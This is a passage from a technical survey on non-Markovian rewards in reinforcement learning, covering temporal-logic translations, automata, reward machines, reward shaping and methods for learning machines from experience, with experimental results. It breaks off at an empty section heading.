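Neither of Bacchus and colleagues' papers reported an implementation. Thiébaux and colleagues built one, called NMRDPP, which runs all three PLTL translations and their own method, FLTL. They ran tests on four hand-written families of problems and many random ones, varying how actions change the world, the type of reward, the wording of the formula, and whether the rewarded events were possible or worth pursuing.

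The type of reward mattered much more than how actions worked. In random problems with six propositions, less orderly or less predictable actions slowed every method slightly but generally didn't change their ranking by speed, while changing the reward did. The results below are for the hand-written problems with n propositions, where n ranged from 1 to 12. PLTLSTR(A) is a version of PLTLSTR that first works out which augmented states the agent can reach.

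| Reward | Growth of the smallest equivalent MDP | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time all n propositions are true | constant factor | PLTLSTR(A) | PLTLMIN |
| The n propositions in sequence from the start | proportional to n | FLTL | PLTLSTR |
| Two consecutive propositions on consecutive steps | polynomial in n | PLTLSTR | FLTL |
| All n propositions true n steps ago | proportional to 2ⁿ | PLTLSTR | PLTLMIN |

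PLTLSTR was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, which happened in the last row for larger values of n. The PLTL methods did badly on long sequences because splitting a formula into parts loses the order of events, and the program then has to reconstruct it. PLTLSIM was often ten times slower than PLTLMIN, and Thiébaux and colleagues left it out of most of their comparisons.

The wording of a formula also affected the running time of every PLTL method. For example, "n steps ago, all the propositions were true" means the same as "the first proposition was true n steps ago, and so was the second", and so on for the rest, but the second wording contains n times as many temporal parts.

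PLTLMIN was also not minimal when several formulas carried the same reward. Thiébaux and colleagues tested a case where the agent received an equal reward for each proposition that was true one step earlier. The state needs to record only the total reward due, but PLTLMIN also recorded which formulas produced it. With FLTL, the augmented MDP was at most 3 times the size of the original in most problem families, while with PLTLMIN the ratio grew in proportion to n.

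For rules of the form "coffee k steps after a request", the best method depended on which half of the rule was irrelevant. When the coffee machine was broken, the PLTL methods did well because "coffee" was always false, so requests made no difference. FLTL still tracked each request until the coffee failed to appear. When nobody asked for coffee, FLTL did well because its formula never changed, while PLTLSTR still kept its variables for past requests. The same pattern appeared when the coffee or the request was possible but took more effort than it was worth.

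A test with an elevator was closer to a practical problem. The agent earned 50 the first time it delivered each passenger, 2 for a non-stop trip, 10 for taking a passenger in one direction only, and 5 for delivering a passenger who needed supervision if the supervisor had been in the elevator the whole time. PLTLSIM and PLTLSTR quickly ran out of memory, and FLTL was the fastest, but the programs could handle only very small buildings. In a planning competition in 2000, a planner for the classical version of the problem had found optimal solutions with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds, on a much less powerful machine.

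### From formulas to automata

Later work relies on temporal logics for finite sequences. LTLf has the future operators "next" and "until", but evaluates them over a history that ends. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, use it together with a stronger logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions. These are patterns in which a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "repeated any number of times, including none". An outstanding promise becomes

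⟨true\*; promised; (¬helped ∧ ¬released)\*⟩end

The pattern is any number of steps of any kind, then a promise, then any number of steps without help or release. The agent receives the reward at each step where its history so far fits this pattern.

LTLf looks forwards and PLTL looks backwards, but they can express the same rules, though some are easier to write in one direction. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example that every time you took the bus, you had bought a new ticket beforehand. With past operators, this is "it has always been true that takeBus → ⊖(¬takeBus S buyTicket)". The future version is longer and harder to read. Swapping each past operator for its future counterpart would change the meaning, so that a robot that has obtained a permit to enter a room becomes a robot that will obtain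 one later. Converting past formulas into automata also has a much better worst case.

An automaton here is a machine with a finite number of states that reads the history one step at a time and changes state by fixed rules. It is in one of its final states exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. The automaton for a broken promise has three states: "nothing owed", "promise outstanding" and "promise outstanding at the deadline", which is final. The automaton moves on from the last two in the same way, and they are separate only because it needs a final state to signal that the penalty is due. Reward machines don't need the extra state because they can attach rewards to moves between states.

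Brafman and colleagues build one automaton for each reward formula and combine them with the original MDP. If there are m formulas, an augmented state is

(q₁, …, qₘ, s)

where s is the ordinary state and each q is the current state of one automaton. The ordinary part changes with the same probabilities as before. Each automaton reads the current state and action and makes its one permitted move, and the agent receives the formula's number if that move ends in a final state. The result satisfies the definition of equivalence.

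This makes the rules easy to revise. If the designer has a reward for promises and adds one for gratitude, the program adds one automaton and leaves the others unchanged. Brafman and colleagues also prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, no two states of the combined automaton can merge without losing track of one of the formulas. Losing track may be harmless if several formulas carry the same reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that caused trouble for PLTLMIN.

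An agent that promises never to reveal a secret can break the promise on any day, but nobody can tell that it has kept the promise until the last day. For cases like this, Brafman and colleagues add an action "stop" and a proposition "done", which becomes true when the agent stops. Requiring "done" in every reward formula means that the agent receives rewards only for its complete history.

Automata are also useful when an agent learns from images. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a navigation task inspired by the video game Minecraft, in which the current image shows at most the item the agent is on, not the items it has already visited. Tracking the state of the automaton alongside the image supplies the missing history.

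### What past temporal logic cannot express

Suppose a flatmate agrees to take out the bins every second evening, and the state doesn't include the date. In LDLf, the rule is

⟨(true; true)\*; true; bins⟩end

which rewards taking out the bins on evenings 2, 4, 6 and so on. The automaton needs only one bit to keep track of the evenings, and the bit flips each time. But no PLTL formula expresses this rule, and neither does any LTLf formula.

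Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) summarise the results that explain this. Hans Kamp showed that, over sequences, temporal logic can express exactly what first-order logic can, where first-order logic is logic with "for every step" and "for some step". Robert McNaughton showed that first-order logic defines exactly the star-free languages, which are the sets of sequences that can be built by joining sequences end to end, combining sets and taking everything outside a set, without using the star for repetition. In the smallest automaton for such a set, repeating the same input never causes an endless cycle through several states. The bit for the bins does cycle in this way, but the bit for the promise doesn't, since promising twice leaves the promise outstanding and helping twice leaves nothing owed.

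Both rules need only one bit of memory, and a designer could add the bit for the bins by hand, so the limit doesn't concern the amount of memory. LDLf removes the limit because it can express every pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. Smith and Vardi (2021) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that checking whether at least one history could satisfy a formula is equally hard in the worst case for LTLf and LDLf, even though LDLf can express more.

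LDLf is also convenient for rules that describe a procedure. Brafman and colleagues consider a physician who should check a patient and then update the patient's record, repeat this for any number of patients, and upload the records from time to time and always at the end. The LDLf formula is ⟨((check; update)\*; upload)\*⟩end, while their LTLf version has five clauses. They also define "if" and "while" in LDLf, so a designer can reward an agent for following a short program, such as "if it is hot and the air conditioning is off, turn it on."

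PLTL, LTLf and LDLf cannot express a rule that requires unlimited counting. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. Promises can also require unlimited counting. If an agent may promise any number of identical favours and has to perform exactly as many as it promised, no fixed number of bits is enough to track how many it owes. The equivalence theorem still allows a record that stores this number, but the designer has to supply the counter because no formula in these logics will produce it.

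## What is a reward machine, and how does an agent learn with one?

Turning a formula into an automaton gives an agent an ordinary MDP to learn in, but the agent still has to discover its rewards by trial and error. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) saw little reason for this, because somebody programmed the reward function and could show the agent the program, even though the agent may not know how the world will respond to its actions. They proposed writing the reward function as a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes in events, records the relevant past in its current state and outputs rewards. The machine shows the agent, for example, that delivering coffee has two stages, and the agent can use this to learn faster.

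### The parts of the machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later tidied up the definition. In its simple form, a reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states
- an initial machine state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, in which the task is over
- a transition function δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward

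P is a set of propositions that name events, such as "coffee" and "office", and 2^P is the set of all combinations of them. Both functions take the current machine state and the set of events that just happened. A separate labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2^P, determines those events from the agent's previous state, its action and its new state.

In the full definition, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of a number. A designer needs this if the reward also depends on details that aren't events, such as how much force a robot applies at its joints.

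The standard example is an office laid out as a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent moves one square at a time and has to take coffee from a coffee machine to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The reward machine has the states "no coffee", "has coffee" and "finished". It moves from "no coffee" to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine. When the agent then reaches the office, the reward machine moves to "finished" and the agent earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration also moves the reward machine to "finished", but earns nothing.

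Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace a short delivery through a machine of this kind:

| Move | New square | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | no coffee | 0 |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | has coffee | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | has coffee | 0 |
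| down | (4, 4) | office | finished | 1 |

Suppose the agent skips the coffee machine and moves down twice. Its last move is the same as in the table, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it earns nothing, so the reward is non-Markovian if the state is only the agent's square. If the state pairs the square with the reward machine's state, moving down from ((4, 5), has coffee) always earns 1 and moving down from ((4, 5), no coffee) always earns 0.

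These pairs are the states of a new MDP, the product of the environment and the machine. If p is the probability of a move in the environment, the probability in the product is

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The machine state is the record used in the equivalence theorem, so every policy for the product has the same value in the original problem. In the office, the task is still going on in 108 × 2 = 216 of the product's pairs.

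A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Larger machines can express any reward that depends on patterns a finite automaton can recognise but, like LDLf, they cannot express rewards that require unlimited counting.

### Learning on the pairs

The simplest way to use the machine is to run a standard learning algorithm on the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

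q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the task has just ended, the γ term is zero. The estimates lead to an optimal policy in the long run if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

On the product, the agent learns q(s, u, a) instead of q(s, a), where u is the machine state. The guarantee still holds because the product is an ordinary MDP, but learning can be very slow. Suppose all estimates start at 0. If the agent wanders into the office without coffee, it receives no reward and its estimates stay at 0. It won't learn that entering the office with coffee is valuable until it happens to do so, which may take a long time in a large building.

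### Using one experience for every machine state

An agent that has the reward machine can learn more from the same walk. It knows that it moved from (4, 5) into the office, and it can look up the reward for that move in each of the machine's states. In "has coffee", the reward would have been 1. With α = 0.5, the agent can therefore raise its estimate for moving down in ((4, 5), has coffee) from 0 to 0.5, although it has never carried coffee. It may already know the way to the office by the time it finds the coffee machine.

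The 2018 paper calls this method Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). The 2020 paper describes a version called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), which adds two lines to the ordinary Q-learning algorithm. QRM and CRM make identical updates when the agent stores its estimates in a table. They differ with neural networks, because QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input.

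An agent can also reuse experience across tasks. If it passes the office while on patrol, it can use that experience to improve its policy for delivering mail.

The method keeps the optimal policy, which Toro Icarte and colleagues prove for QRM by showing that each of its updates is also a Q-learning update on the product. The imagined experience has the right probabilities because the machine state doesn't affect where an action takes the agent. For example, walking down from (4, 5) leads to the office whether or not the agent has coffee.

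*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) shows what can go wrong without this condition in environments whose dynamics differ between phases. An experience from one phase is a valid sample for every machine state in that phase, but if the agent is mistaken about the phase, it updates all of those states with a sample from the wrong dynamics. Promises could cause a similar problem. If a friend is more likely to phone after hearing a promise, an agent can't use a morning when it made no promise to learn what happens after it makes one.

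Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each move between the reward machine's states, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This method often learns quickly, but it can settle on a worse policy. The policy for getting coffee is trained to reach a coffee machine as soon as possible, so the agent goes to the nearest one even if another is much closer to the office.

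### Shaping the reward

Reuse doesn't help an agent that rarely reaches any reward in any machine state. Reward shaping addresses this by adding small rewards along the way. Arbitrary extra rewards can change which policy is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind is safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions almost entirely cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) once discounted, and so on. If the potential is 0 when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

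A reward machine can supply the potentials automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any event it likes. With γ = 0.9, "has coffee" is worth 1, because the reward is one event away, and "no coffee" is worth 0.9. They use the negatives of these values as the potentials. Each step without coffee now earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and each step with coffee earns 0.1. Picking up the coffee earns 0, and delivering it earns 2.

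The four-move delivery in the table was worth 0.9³ = 0.729 before shaping and is now worth 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629, exactly 0.9 more. Oddly, the agent now earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has any coffee. This does no harm in the long run, because an agent that wanders forever without coffee also collects 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. Both were worth 0 before shaping, so they are still equally good. But the reward for breaking things could mislead an agent while it is still learning.

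Shaping from automata began with planning, where a program knows the probabilities in advance and searches ahead for good actions. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, translate formulas into automata and give higher potentials to states closer to a final state. In their example, a robot earns a reward for ensuring that a patient takes medication after lunch. The potential is 0 before lunch, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. If γ is 1, the robot receives a shaping reward of 50 as soon as lunch is over and another 50 when the patient takes the medication.

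Because their planning problems stop after a fixed number of steps, they also subtract any potential left at the end. The robot gains 50 when a patient has lunch but no medication, and loses that 50 if the problem ends there. Without the subtraction, the robot could gain reward by doing only half the task.

They tested this on a problem in which a student earns a reward only by passing every course, with all prerequisites in the right order. With four years of four courses each, four versions of the leading planner PROST failed in all 30 runs without shaping and succeeded in all 30 with it. In a second test, the planner had to keep any square of a 3 × 3 grid from burning for more than two turns in a row, with 100 points for each square. PROST ran out of memory without shaping but averaged 617 to 637 points with it, compared with 263 for doing nothing.

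Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places are another common way to help an agent find rewards, but the usual ones don't have the cancelling form and may change the best policy. They can also lower performance. In one experiment in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, where agents already received rewards for progress along a hidden path, adding such a bonus reduced one network's success rate from 75% to 61%.

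### The original experiments

The 2018 paper compared QRM with three other methods: Q-learning on the product, a hierarchical method, and a version of that hierarchical method that uses the reward machine to remove useless options. Each agent had to learn several tasks in the same environment.

The first environment was the office, with four tasks and 30 independent trials. QRM soon learned to do all four tasks optimally. The hierarchical methods settled on worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when training ended after about 50,000 steps. The second environment was a grid world modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting iron and wood and then using a factory to make a bridge. The ranking was similar over ten random maps, with three trials on each. In the third, the agent steered a ball around a box and had to touch other moving balls in a given order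 of colours. The agents used neural networks because positions and speeds were continuous. This meant QRM's guarantee no longer held, but QRM still did best.

These results showed that reuse worked, but they probably exaggerated the gap with the hierarchical methods. The 2018 paper scored each policy by its discounted reward as a share of the best possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The 2020 paper switched to average reward per step, which gives the same policy about 0.96. It also tested agents on single tasks, because readers of the first paper had concluded that QRM worked only with several tasks. CRM still beat Q-learning on the hardest office task, but by less than when it could share experience among four tasks.

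In tests on a simulated running robot with six joints, the benefit of reuse depended on the task. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. CRM learned to complete about 9 laps. The hierarchical method completed about 6, because it ran at full speed to each point and then overshot. An agent that used only the product was no better than random after 30 million steps. In the other task, the robot had to run past a series of markers and received a large reward only at the last one. CRM's method of imagining the robot in a different machine state rarely brought that reward closer. The hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM needed 120 in its better runs and was unreliable.

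Reward shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two grid worlds but not in the continuous environments. So shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy does not necessarily help the agent find it sooner.

Reuse also takes more computation, since the agent makes an update for every machine state after each step. In the Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, CRM ran for 49 minutes on average and Q-learning for 1.3 minutes. The extra computation is worthwhile if each step means moving a real robot, but less so if the environment is a fast simulation.

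### Faster learning and clocks

QRM and CRM do not build a model of the environment. The 2020 paper suggested that agents that do build one might also benefit from a reward machine, which has turned out to be right. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) introduces QR-MaxRM, an algorithm that is given the reward machine and learns the environment's dynamics separately. In tests that included the office world, it needed about a hundredth as much experience as the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousandth.

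*About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so that a reward can depend on how long something took as well as on the order of events. The agent can then reuse an experience by working out what would have happened if the clocks had shown different times or it had waited longer. In a taxi task and a frozen-lake task, this led to higher returns and shorter journeys. Clocks would suit promises with deadlines, which otherwise need a separate machine state for each day remaining.

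### Writing machines from descriptions and pictures

All these methods start with a machine and a labelling function that an expert has written by hand. Language models can now do much of this work. In *ARM-FM*, Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give a model a description of the task and a picture of the environment. The model writes the machine, the code that detects events, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the result, and the two models repeat this process for several rounds. A person can also make corrections.

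The agent receives the instruction for its current machine state as a list of numbers. Similar instructions have similar numbers, so what the agent learns about blue keys can help it with red ones. This can also help an agent cope with a machine it has never seen, a problem that Toro Icarte and colleagues had left open. After training on two tasks, an agent solved a third that combined familiar steps in a new way. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent with a generated machine consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while one rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

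The event-detecting code in ARM-FM needs access to the inner workings of the simulation, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by having a vision-language model answer simple questions about images, such as "Is the drawer open?" A language model writes the reward machine, which keeps track of what has already happened.

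One of their tests shows why this division of labour helps. They used the vision-language model to estimate how far an agent had got with the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from images in shuffled order. The model scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect, because an image of the agent on its way to the circle doesn't show whether it has been to the triangle. The score rose to 0.88 when they coloured visited objects yellow, a form of state augmentation that made the past visible in the present image. It rose to 0.99 when they used the model's own labels to split the task at the triangle and judged each half separately.

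Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the whole method, RM-VLM, on twelve tasks in three environments: a grid with coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer and a window, and a 3D room seen from the agent's viewpoint. They compared it with three methods without a reward machine. One imitates the behaviour recorded in the training data, and the other two use a vision-language model to judge either progress or success on the task as a whole. RM-VLM did better than all three on every task. The table shows the tasks on which RM-VLM had its highest and lowest success rates in each environment.

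| Task | RM-VLM | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit red, green and blue triangles in order, repeatedly | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit red, blue and green objects in order, avoiding triangles | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Arm: open the drawer and the window | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Arm: close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
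| Room: pick up a ball, a box and another ball | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Room: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The two weakest results have different causes. In the room, true labels hardly help, so the difficulty must be in learning the policy. With the robot arm, true labels raise the success rate from 0.53 to 0.97. The vision-language model was right only 59% of the time about whether the window was fully open, while always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. But bad labels aren't the whole explanation, because a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on the same task, though it did worse on two other tasks.

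The agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of trusting every label, which limits the damage from wrong ones. This raised the success rate for opening the drawer and window from 0.59 to 0.98. The method requires an error rate for the vision-language model on each event, which the researchers estimate from a small set of correctly labelled recordings.

The language model wrote a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts when it also had to choose the events. The other six were malformed, for instance because they allowed two different moves after the same event. When an expert supplied the list of events, the model succeeded in all 120 attempts if it first split the task into parts. When it had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three of the four robot-arm tasks, which can be completed in several orders. The success rates in the table come from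 agents trained with machines written by experts, so they measure the labelling and the learning but not the risk of a malformed machine.

In these tests, a machine is correct if it matches an expert's version of the description. The description itself may leave something out, and Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't solve this problem. If somebody asks for a machine that rewards bringing coffee to the office and forgets to mention the decorations, the agent will walk through them whenever that route is shorter.

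## Can an agent learn which past events matter?

A language model can write a reward machine only if somebody can describe the task. But a robot might receive a reward for some cups of coffee and not others, with no explanation. It then has to work out from experience that orders matter and the colour of the cup doesn't.

### Inferring the machine from rewards

Gaon and Brafman have the agent log its histories, separating those that ended in a reward from those that didn't. A program then looks for an automaton that accepts the first group and rejects the second. The agent learns on pairs made up of an ordinary state and an automaton state, as it would with a reward machine, and the program revises the automaton as new evidence comes in.

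They tried two such programs. The first, L\*, relies on a teacher who can say whether a particular sequence earns a reward and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a sequence that it misclassifies. L\* distinguishes histories by their continuations, as in the definition of the smallest record, but it tries only a finite list of continuations. It distinguishes "someone ordered coffee" from "nobody ordered coffee" once the list includes "deliver coffee".

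Since there is no teacher, the agent has to answer the questions itself. For the first kind, it tries to act out the sequence and checks whether it gets a reward. For the second, it searches its log for a contradiction and, if there is none, keeps exploring until it finds one. Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy if a finite automaton can recognise the rewarded histories, the underlying learning algorithm converges, and the agent never stops trying every action. This may take a long time. If each step goes as planned with probability 0.6, the agent needs about 27,000 attempts on average to act out a particular sequence of twenty steps.

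The second program, EDSM, learns from whatever histories are in the log. It arranges them in a tree and merges branches as long as no rewarded history ends up in the same state as an unrewarded one. Each merge is a guess about histories the agent has never seen, and a wrong guess early can ruin the result. For any program, finding the exact automaton from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can reliably find even an approximately correct one.

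In the simplest experiment, the agent chose repeatedly among several levers and earned a reward for a particular sequence, such as pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. An ordinary learner settles on a single lever and earns nothing. L\* did well here because the agent could try any sequence of pulls. EDSM often produced several wrong automata before finding the right one.

The second experiment used a robot on a 5 × 5 grid with two stains and two pieces of fruit. Its actions failed 40% of the time. When picking fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned both stains, an agent with the correct automaton needed about 2 million steps to find the best policy. EDSM came close after about 8 million, while L\* had made little progress after 25 million because the robot could rarely reproduce the sequences L\* needed to test. When the robot was rewarded for picking fruit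 straight after two moves to the right, L\* found the best policy after about 10 million steps and EDSM got stuck.

Some of the automata recorded more than the rule. In one case, EDSM did slightly better than an agent with the correct automaton, because its automaton partly encoded where the objects were on that map. That information would probably not help on another map.

The agent also has to try different histories, not just different actions. Once it finds a reward, it tends to repeat the path that led there, so its log fills up with nearly identical histories. An agent that had kept every promise so far would have no evidence that breaking one reduces its reward.

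The method also assumes that the same history always earns the same reward. If coffee earns a reward on three mornings in ten, the agent may be missing an event that matters, or the reward may be random. Gaon and Brafman leave this problem open.

### How much experience is enough?

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* offers a guarantee for a limited amount of experience, but for an easier problem. Its algorithm, QR-Max, has to learn the reward machine's rules but receives the machine's current state after every step. This is as if the kitchen had a light that was on whenever an order was outstanding, and the robot had to learn what turned it on and off.

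With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which QR-Max's policy is more than ε worse than optimal is at most of the order of

(HU/p) log(U/δ)

H is how many steps ahead the agent has to consider, given the discount factor. If its policy is not yet nearly optimal, p is the least chance that it will meet something unfamiliar within those H steps. U is the number of samples it may need:

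U = |S||A|m + |S||Q|

Here |S|, |A| and |Q| are the numbers of states, actions and machine states, and m is the number of times the agent must try an action in a state to estimate where it leads. The second term has no m because a deterministic machine always responds the same way, so the agent needs to observe each move only once.

R-max, an older algorithm that treats each pair of a state and a machine state as a separate state, needs |S||Q||A|m samples. In an office with 108 squares, four actions and five machine states, with m set to 39 as in the paper's experiments, QR-Max needs up to 17,388 samples and R-max up to 84,240. QR-Max needs fewer because it learns where each action leads only once, instead of relearning it for each machine state.

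In an office of this size, QR-Max took 24,222 steps on average to match the optimal policy, while R-max took 272,080. QR-MaxRM, which is also given the machine's rules, took 3,125. So even with the light on the wall, learning took almost eight times as many steps without the rules.

Without the light, the guarantee no longer applies, and the paper leaves the task of inferring the machine's state to future work. An agent that has to discover for itself that promises matter has no such light, and Gaon and Brafman guarantee only that it will succeed in the limit.

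### When the events are uncertain

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows which events occurred, but in practice the labelling function makes mistakes. These mistakes are especially harmful when the agent is also learning the machine, because a mislabelled history looks like evidence for a different rule.

Even a good sensor can provide weak evidence. Parac and colleagues consider an office where 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is some is only

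(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

because there are so many squares where a false alarm is possible. A promise detector would have the same problem if promises were rare.

The Prob-IRM method draws several plausible clean histories from each noisy one. It then looks for a simple machine that fits most of them, and can leave the unlikely ones unexplained. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state, as in RM-VLM. It also knows for certain whether each attempt succeeded or failed, and it learns a new machine if its probabilities have matched these outcomes poorly. Knowing the outcome for certain is a strong assumption for promises, since people don't always find out that someone has broken one.

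Parac and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. Only the sensor for the first event in each task could be wrong. When it reported the event, it was right with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the test. (Because only two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, even 0.8 requires a sensor that is about 99.5% accurate.) The agent did about as well as one with a handwritten machine, except when visiting four places at 0.8, where one set of maps proved too difficult. An earlier method that treated every label as correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

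With all reports at 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four, and did far worse with five. An agent needs some successful attempts with correct labels to learn from, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each required event has a 0.8 chance of a correct label, the chance that all the labels are correct is 0.51 for three events and 0.33 for five.

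Surprisingly, when every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, agents that learned their own machine did better than agents given the correct one. The correct machine lets the agent finish at once if it detects coffee and the office together. Each step adds a small probability that this has happened, and over a long attempt the total can grow large enough to end the attempt early. The learned machines accumulated this probability more slowly.

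### Learning without a labelling function

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function. Their machines' transitions depend directly on the raw state, through conditions such as "x is between 5 and 6, and y is between 5 and 6". The agent starts with a single-state machine. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the agent saves that history, and a constraint solver looks for the smallest machine that fits all the saved histories. A person supplies the possible conditions in one version, while in the other the solver also chooses the numbers in them.

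In one task, a robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. On a grid, the agent learned an optimal policy and a machine that always gave the right rewards. The learned machine had one state fewer than the original because the task ended with the last reward. With continuous positions, the edges of one learned region were off by up to 0.002, and the policies were good but not optimal. Agents given the correct machine weren't optimal there either.

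The method is guaranteed to find an equivalent machine in the limit, but only if the available conditions can describe the events. Ranges of coordinates can describe an office, but a promise might be spoken words, a signature or a nod, and it is hard to see what ranges of pixel values would pick out all of these.

A more flexible method is to train a neural network to recognize the events. In *DeepDFA* (2026), the agent knows the rule, for example that it must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, but not what these things look like. The network assigns each image a probability for each event, and an automaton with fixed rules turns these probabilities into a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual rewards.

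How well this works depends on the rewards. If the agent earns a reward only after visiting all three items, the network learns nothing from an unsuccessful attempt. A success shows that the last image contained one of the three items, but not which one. Rewarding each stage of progress helps. But when the agent may visit the items in any order, they are interchangeable under the rule, so its rewards can't show which item is the pickaxe. Similarly, if a rule treated promises and orders alike, its rewards couldn't teach a network to tell them apart.

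A test on surveillance videos gave the network more help, with a correct answer for every frame. The system had to recognise when two people were meeting or moving together, and it was given a rule for how these activities depend on simpler ones such as walking and standing close. It scored 0.85 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for the best network without the rule. There were only three test videos and scores varied a good deal between runs, so this is modest evidence that the rule helped.

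### Memory inside a neural network

An agent can use a recurrent network instead of events and machines. The network passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, and training can turn these numbers into a record of the past. Parac and colleagues compared their method with such a network, which never learned to do any of the three office tasks reliably, even with perfect sensors.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested five networks with memory, and one without, on three tasks. In the first, the agent had to find an invisible path, and every wrong step sent it back to the start. In the second, it had to find a cue and use it much later to choose between two directions, so guessing would succeed half the time. In the third, it saw ten symbols and had to repeat them in reverse order. The table shows success rates when the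 tasks gave a reward only on completion. The bonus is an extra reward for unfamiliar observations.

| Network | Path | Path, with bonus | Cue | Cue, with bonus | Ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
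| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

No network did well on every task. GRU and LSTM could repeat ten symbols but hardly ever followed the path, even with the bonus. RetNet was much better at the path but couldn't repeat the symbols at all. The bonus helped three networks a lot on the cue task, because they had to find the cue before they could learn to remember it.

The path task also shows that a record can be enough to determine the reward but not enough to act well. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and a machine with a single state can express that without any memory of the path. But the agent can't see the path, so it has to remember it to reach the goal, and nothing in the reward directly teaches it to remember. When the researchers added a small reward for each step of progress along the path, RetNet's success rate rose from 0.16 to 0.75 without any bonus.

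### When people supply the reward

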